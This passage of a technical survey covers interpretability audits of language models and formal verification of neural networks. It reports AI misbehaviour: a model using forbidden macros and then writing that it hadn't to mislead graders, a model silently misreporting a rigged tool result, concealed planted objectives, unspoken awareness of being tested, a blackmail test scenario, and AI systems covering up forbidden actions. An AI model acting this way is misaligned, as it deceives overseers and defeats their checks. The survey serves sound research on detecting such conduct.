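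All these results come from a single planted flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the flawed model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked, and they differ in how the developers planted it and trained them to conceal it. The benchmark includes an auditing agent whose tools researchers can switch on and off. Planted flaws may still be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave stronger traces in the activations than the broad training of a commercial model.

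### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the user had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

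The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Those other languages served as a control, since a verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would have named them too. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The verbaliser's descriptions provided only a hypothesis; the evidence came from the training data, which anyone with access could check. Retraining the model without those examples would most directly test whether they caused the fault.

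In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they also referred to deception at the moment it misreported the result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active before the tool ran, contributed more to the answer than one for numbers ending in 92. The graph therefore supports the account of where the answer came from, but not the mention of deception.

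In a more troubling case, from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of the model's internal representations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had never written that this was its purpose. The experiment with rewards for even numbers was an attempt to study such hidden reasoning in a simpler setting.

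### Unspoken awareness of a test

Developers simulate dangerous situations to test how a model behaves in them. If the model's activations encode that the situation is a test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it may also encode this without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases by choosing 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and describing the activation at each token. If a grading model found a reference to being tested in any description, they counted the whole response as aware. On a sample of 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

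By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. The rate of awareness was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark.

A control is essential here because each response gets 50 chances to trigger the grader. If just one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of all responses would count as aware. The researchers applied the same procedure to real conversations. It flagged fewer than 1% of those from ordinary use of claude.ai and 2 of 50 (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true rate for Claude Code could be anywhere from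 about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% figure is clearly above that range, but an evaluation at 6% may not differ from normal programming work.

Nobody can verify these readings directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell as expected. It rose on all six evaluations they tried when they pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This makes the measure useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was aware of the test in exactly 26% of cases.

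The method can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states in writing. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. The model's responses mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed the sentence about a test. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test.

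### How little a clean audit rules out

Suppose a response is 5,000 tokens long and a dangerous thought is readable at 20 of them. An auditor who samples 50 will probably miss it:

```
chance that any given token is in the sample  = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01
chance of missing all 20                      ≈ 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82
chance of finding at least one                ≈ 0.18
```

To have a 95% chance of finding the thought, the auditor would need to sample about 700 tokens. At roughly 500 tokens per description, this would produce 350,000 tokens of text about a single response. If the verbaliser mentions the thought at only half of the 20 positions, the chance of finding it with 50 samples drops to about 10%.

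Planted flaws provide another way to judge a clean result. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit with no false alarms finds nothing. How much this should reassure the assessor depends on how often the same kind of audit finds such objectives when they exist:

```
finds them 15% of the time:  0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%
finds them 90% of the time:  0.1 × 0.10 / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%
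```

An audit that finds no flaw barely lowers the estimated probability that the model has one if the auditor succeeds as rarely as the automated auditors did without training data. Human teams with the data succeeded in all three attempts, but at 95% confidence their true success rate could be as low as 37%. Neither success rate is likely to hold for a different kind of flaw.

A clean audit therefore means little unless the report states how many responses and tokens the auditors examined, which tools and layers they used, and how often the same procedure finds planted flaws. For positive findings, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting control results, a measure of uncertainty and any rival explanations the evidence doesn't rule out. It also recommends that researchers state whether they are describing what a model encodes or what causes its behaviour. In the rigged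 calculator case, for example, a report should separate the well-supported claim about the answer from the unsupported claim about deception.

### How much assurance laboratories expect

In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Developers would use the eventual tool, which he compared to a brain scan, to look for tendencies such as deception or power-seeking before releasing a model.

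A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current methods make too many errors and leave too much of a model unexplained to rule out deception. He didn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since one method might catch what another misses. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

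Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research.

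Lindsey explained that developers already need these methods to understand misbehaviour and catch it during training and use. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

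The evidence so far fits Nanda's view better than Amodei's goal. Auditors have traced a real fault to its source with these tools, but they still miss most planted flaws when they lack the training data. The developments Lindsey describes make reading activations more important without making the readings more accurate.

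## Proving properties of a network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for every input in the set S, whereas an audit covers only the inputs that the auditor tried. The verifier searches for an input in S whose output violates the condition P. It may return one as a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time without settling whether one exists.

The verifier needs only the network's weights and the order of its calculations. Nobody has to find out what any neuron represents, unless the property involves a concept that the raw input doesn't define, such as a pedestrian.

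### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier verification tools for neural networks had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft computers, and they explored replacing it with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million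 simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so some encounters always remain untested.

A ReLU neuron is active if it passes its input on and inactive if it returns zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex method can determine whether a counterexample exists. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU's rule, and it repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds it had derived often determined the states of the rest.

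Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The third concerns an intruder that approaches almost head-on:

```
S:  distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
    intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
    intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own
    own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960
P:  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

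Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight hours in total. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove the first property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. After 11 hours, it found a counterexample to the eighth property, an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

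Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, takes exponentially long on some networks. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute whether at least one of them is 1:

```
1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))
```

Many such neurons can together form a network that has a counterexample exactly when a given puzzle of a type called 3-SAT has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. This result concerns the worst case. On the ACAS Xu networks, the longest chains of nested splits involved between 21 and 69 neurons on average, depending on the property.

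### Interval bounds and splitting into cases

Most current verifiers start with a cheaper calculation. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the stop-sign network still recognises the photograph (1, 0.9, 0.2) when each input changes by up to 0.2, within the permitted range from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer:

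```
x1 in [0.8, 1]     x2 in [0.7, 1]     x3 in [0, 0.4]
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)   in [0.5, 1]
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1)   in [0, 0.4]
y  = 2·h1 − h2           in [0.6, 2]
```

The lowest possible y is above the threshold of 0.5, so these few sums prove the answer for every photograph in the region. If the inputs can change by 0.25, the same method decides nothing:

```
x1 in [0.75, 1]    x2 in [0.65, 1]    x3 in [0, 0.45]
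h1 in [0.4, 1]     h2 in [0, 0.45]    y ≥ 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35
```

The bound is too pessimistic. The lowest value of h1 requires a redness of 0.75 and the highest value of h2 requires a redness of 1, and no photograph has both. The verifier can recover the lost information by considering the two states of h2 separately. (The other neuron, h1, is active throughout the region.)

```
h2 inactive:   y = 2·h1 ≥ 0.8
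h2 active:     y = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 + x3 − 1)
                 = x1 + 2·x2 − x3 − 1
                 ≥ 0.75 + 1.3 − 0.45 − 1 = 0.60
```

In either case y is above 0.5, so the answer is proved after all.

In a deep network, interval bounds become looser from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used intervals instead of a more precise method for some of the intermediate layers. This moved the output bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

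### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

The more precise method is linear relaxation, which keeps track of the fact that several neurons depend on the same input. If the number z going into a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, a straight line gives an upper bound on the neuron's output:

```
ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)
```

A second line bounds it from below. A method called CROWN replaces every undecided neuron with such a pair of lines and works backwards from the output until the bound is a linear function of the original inputs. For changes of up to 0.25 in the stop-sign network, the number going into h2 lies between −0.25 and 0.45, so:

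```
h2 ≤ 0.643·(x1 + x3 − 0.75)
y  ≥ 1.357·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.643·x3 − 1.518 ≥ 0.51
```

This is just enough to prove the answer without a split. If the inputs can change by up to 0.26, the true minimum is 0.56, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only 0.47, so the verifier has to split. At 0.28 the property is false, and the verifier can return the counterexample (0.72, 0.62, 0.48), for which y is 0.48.

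Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits the problem by a neuron's state or an input's range and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, this always produces an answer for a ReLU network, because fixing every neuron's state leaves only linear functions.

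The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after two refinements. α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. These can be anything from 0 to 1, and the program adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible. β stands for extra variables that add each split's conditions to the bound calculation. The program then doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every case, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

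Memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. They divided the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But they found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, and their method doesn't divide the slopes.

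### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each example, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network then tends to learn weights for which simple bounds are tight.

This usually costs accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Colour values run from 0 to 255:

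| Permitted change to every colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The wider network for changes of 2 steps is more accurate than the standard one but has fewer proofs. Slow verification may explain part of that difference, since the verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and left more than twice as many images undecided for the wider network. Robustness to larger changes also comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A network that is wrong on more than 40% of them would be useless for most critical purposes, however many proofs it has.

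### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the network's arithmetic, so it works for networks of any size. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the most common answer stays the same for every image within a distance R of the original:

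```
R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)      in the worst case, where p_B = 1 − p_A
```

Here p_A is the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.58.

The theorem is exact, but the program can only estimate p_A from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 1.09. The guarantee covers every image within the radius, including those nobody sampled, but there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the sampling was misleading and the stated radius is too large. The guarantee also applies only to the majority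 vote, so the original network, run once without noise, may still give a different answer inside the radius.

R is easy to misread because it measures the overall distance between two images. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.95 allows a single value to change by 0.95, or all of them to change equally by only about 0.0024 each, which is 0.6 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

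### Network sizes and results in 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP competition measures how far exact methods have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight participating teams. In July 2026 the organisers tested 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 questions, each with a network, a region, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and answered 94% of them. Some of its results were:

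| Task | Parameters in each network | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
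| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu has become an easy test. Three tools answered all 186 questions within 116 seconds each, including the five that Reluplex had left unanswered in 2017. The overall success rate is harder to interpret, because the people who propose the questions also choose their difficulty. For the photographs in 100 classes, for example, they removed every case that a basic version of CROWN could prove.

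The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in the same state. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases. The traffic-sign networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, and one of them had identified 96% of German road signs correctly in ordinary tests. But α,β-CROWN found wrong answers within the permitted changes for 36 of the 45 questions, so the lack of proofs seems to be due more to the networks' lack of robustness than to the verifiers' limitations.

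Properties other than robustness to small changes can also be proved. Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that estimate from sensor readings how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be proved for these networks are that the estimate stays within an expected range whenever the readings are within given ranges, which is much closer to an engineering requirement than robustness is.

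AI systems have also begun to write verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code in two months, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It came second, with 3,108 answers compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and none of its answers was wrong.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply activations with each other and contain functions such as softmax, for which straight-line bounds are looser than for a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers had also replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. Each pixel value could change by at most one step on a 255-step scale.

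The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the test's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the test can hardly expose a verifier that wrongly reports a proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Ladner and colleagues include the designers' warning that the test may not reveal such errors.

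For language, the competition verifies only a small network with 128 hidden neurons, which decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The network's input comes from a language model, Sentence-BERT, which is not verified. Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and the verifier had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It did so for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A new way of putting the question may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

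Verifiers cannot yet handle a complete language model. In their work on replacement networks, Ladner and Althoff therefore collected the activations that reworded sentences produce at each layer and proved bounds for each layer separately, instead of carrying a set of inputs through the whole model. The desired property is also often false, in which case a better verifier would not help. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2 predicted a different next token in 21% of cases.

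Proving a property of all possible prompts would be even harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and no simple region of the input space contains exactly, say, the prompts that ask for medical advice.

### Small regions and incomplete specifications

Most of these proofs cover a small region around one input. In one set of 100 cases involving a robot's camera, the permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the cases, but a real robot's camera moves much further between two frames. A certified accuracy of 66% likewise describes only a set of test images. Proving a result for a new photograph requires running the verifier on it, and proving a network's accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs takes different methods.

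A better verifier can prove the network's answer for a larger region, but only until the region includes an input that the network gets wrong. For the stop-sign photograph, that happens once each input can change by 0.275. The muddy sign with a redness of 0.5 is far outside this limit, so no verifier can prove the answer for a box that includes it.

The specification can also be wrong. The second ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A missing requirement is more dangerous, because no counterexample reveals it. All ten properties concern the advice for a single moment, so proving them does not show that an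 aircraft that keeps following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs usually treat a network as a function on exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which can differ between processors. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their behaviour. These networks misled every verifier tested. Even a verifier that correctly bounds the exact function can miss what the deployed program does. The networks were designed to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary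 network. The result matters most to an assessor who can't trust the network's supplier.

Verifiers also make rounding errors in their own calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restarted from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

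Verifiers can also contain programming errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN had one. These figures include cases where a counterexample was missing or failed the organisers' check, so not all the incorrect answers were false proofs. Agate had the most, 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

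To catch false proofs, the competition includes questions with known answers. One of the organisers built 100 of them from logic puzzles, using the kind of construction that proves NP-completeness. The α,β-CROWN team contributed another set, in which some questions have hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on rounding. A counterexample now has to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

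### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a user has to take a verifier's report of a proof on trust. Some verifiers therefore write down a proof that a simpler program can check. For the stop-sign photograph with changes of up to 0.25, the proof would list the two cases for h2 and, for each, the multiples of the input limits that rule out a y of 0.5 or less. In the active case these are 1, 2 and 1:

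```
1 × (x1 ≥ 0.75)
2 × (x2 ≥ 0.65)
1 × (−x3 ≥ −0.45)
sum:  x1 + 2·x2 − x3 ≥ 1.60,   so y = x1 + 2·x2 − x3 − 1 ≥ 0.60
```

The checker only has to add these up and confirm that the cases cover everything, regardless of how the verifier found the multiples. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), checking consists mainly of going through the tree of cases and calculating such sums, without any division, which keeps rounding errors small. If a rounding error has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

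The checker then has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to verify, so it makes sense to verify the checker instead, which is easier. The original checker for the verifier Marabou was written in C++ and rounded its calculations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proves the mathematics that the replacement relies on.

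The proofs can be extremely large, because they have to cover every case the verifier considered. The verifier also has to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shorten the proofs, which adds 7–20% to the running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network, then proving separately that whatever holds for the simplified network also holds for the original.

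VNN-COMP doesn't require such proofs yet, though its organisers name requiring them as a longer-term goal. The proofs would protect a user against mistakes in the verifier. However, a proof about exact arithmetic wouldn't answer the objection of Szász and colleagues, because the deployed network rounds in ways the proof doesn't describe.

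## Proving that an explanation holds, and stating properties in concepts

A verifier can also prove a statement about an explanation. Suppose someone says that the network classified an image as a stop sign because the object was red and eight-sided. One exact reading is that these two features are enough to determine the answer, so changing anything else, such as the background brightness, would not change it. This can be written as an ordinary specification, where the set S contains every input with the same redness and eight-sidedness, and the property P is that the network gives the same answer.

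A set of input features is sufficient if the answer stays the same whenever those features keep their values, however the other features vary within a stated range. The whole input is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for a sufficient set from which they can't remove any feature without losing sufficiency. Such a set is a sufficient explanation, which much of the literature calls an abductive explanation.

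### Freeing one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one with a short algorithm that calls the verifier once per feature:

```
explanation = all features
for each feature f:
    let f and all features removed so far take any permitted value
    if the verifier proves that the answer cannot change:
        remove f from the explanation
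```

For the stop-sign photograph (1, 0.9, 0.2), let each freed feature range over everything from 0 to 1 and start with the background:

| Features free to vary | Lowest possible y | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 0.8 | Remove background brightness |
| Background brightness, redness | −0.1 | Keep redness |
| Background brightness, eight-sidedness | −1 | Keep eight-sidedness |

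Redness and eight-sidedness are therefore sufficient for this answer, and the background is irrelevant to it. The gradient had given the background a score of −1 and redness a score of 1, which are equal in magnitude.

The method also explains mistakes. For the worn sign that the network missed, (1, 0.7, 1), the sufficient explanation is the eight-sidedness of 0.7 together with the bright background. With those two fixed, y never exceeds 0.4, so the network would have missed the sign whatever its shade of red. The verifier supplies a counterexample for each feature in the explanation. Here, either raising the eight-sidedness to 0.8 or lowering the background brightness to 0.8 would have been enough for the network to recognize the sign.

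### Explanations of images

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested their method on small tables of data with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. Explanations contained about 60% of the features on average and usually took less than a second to compute. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, the average explanation contained 64% of the 784 pixels and took 53 seconds.

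Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, made the explanations smaller in two ways. They let the freed pixels change only by a limited amount, 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. They also tried to remove the pixels with the least effect on the network's confidence first. The table compares their tool with Anchors and LIME, two popular tools that run the network on altered copies of an input and estimate which parts matter:

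| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Traffic signs: pixels | Traffic signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

Anchors is much faster, but its explanations often fail. When Wu and colleagues kept the pixels Anchors had chosen and overlaid the rest with 1,000 other images, the network's answer stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. These changes were much larger than the ones VeriX allows, so the test doesn't show that a VeriX explanation would have passed.

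If the verifier reaches no answer for a pixel, the program keeps that pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still correct but may be larger than necessary. With a faster verifier that often reaches no answer, the digit explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

Proved explanations can look odd because they include parts of the image that must stay empty. The explanation for a handwritten 2 contains black background pixels, since white ones there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Wu and colleagues saw the same in a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. Its explanations followed the painted lines but also included empty tarmac where a line could have been.

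### Why the permitted range and the order matter

A proved explanation can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how far the freed features were allowed to move. If each freed feature in the same photograph, (1, 0.9, 0.2), can now move by at most 0.28, the verifier can free any two of the three features but not all three, so the algorithm returns whichever feature it tries last. If that is the background, the explanation for the stop sign is "the background brightness is 0.2", which is proved but nearly useless as a reason. With a limit of 0.25, the explanation is empty because no permitted change affects the answer.

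Both effects occur in real networks. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 0 for which every pixel becomes irrelevant when the limit is 1%. Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right and were left with the bottom part of the digit. When they started far from the centre, they got a different explanation of the same answer. An assessor should therefore ask for the permitted range and the order of removal, and preferably for more than one explanation.

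### Finding the smallest explanation

The deletion algorithm guarantees that no feature can be removed from the explanation it returns, but a different set of features might be smaller. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with three inputs in which the first two together form a sufficient explanation, but the third is sufficient alone.

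Finding the smallest explanation is much harder than ordinary verification. It means deciding whether fixing some set of at most B features keeps the answer the same for all values of the others. Checking one candidate set is already a verification problem, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. The problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, one level above NP-complete problems. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm needs exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case. Ignatiev and colleagues did not find a smallest explanation for any digit within an hour.

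The difficulty disappears for additive networks, which compute a separate score for each feature and add them up. Suppose the total is 1.0 above the threshold, and freeing each of four features could lower it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Freeing the first three lowers the total by at most 0.9, so fixing the fourth alone is sufficient, and no smaller set is. The number of verifier calls grows only linearly with the number of features.

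However, additive networks can't represent a rule such as "red and eight-sided". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that add up scores for small groups of features. It proves that the problem is again Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even when group size has a fixed limit. The problem becomes manageable if the groups overlap little, or if the user accepts a stricter definition of sufficiency in which a shared feature may take different values in different groups.

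The stop-sign network belongs to this class, because h1 depends on redness and shape, and h2 on redness and background. With changes of up to 0.25, the stricter definition lets redness be 0.75 for h1 and 1 for h2 at the same time. The lowest y is then 0.35, the same pessimistic figure interval bounds gave, so the explanation must include at least one feature even though the true explanation is empty. An explanation under the stricter definition is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still got much smaller explanations than the standard deletion method did.

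Researchers can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary networks. Bassan's *Formal XAI* describes building a smaller, simplified network and ensuring that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The program frees as many features as it can in the simplified network, then gradually makes that network more detailed and frees more. Another approach trains a network to output a small, approximately sufficient set along with its answer, which is faster but doesn't prove that the set is sufficient.

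When a network controls a robot, each decision affects the next input, so Bassan and colleagues define an explanation for a whole sequence of decisions. If a feature stays the same from one step to the next, fixing it at the first step may be enough to explain both decisions, whereas explaining each step separately would list the feature twice.

### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

Some mistakes matter more than others, so ViTaX, the tool presented in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user name the mistake to rule out, for example reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that answer. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can change by a given amount without "60" overtaking "stop". It halves the search range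 with each verifier call, so it needs about 10 calls for 784 pixels instead of 784.

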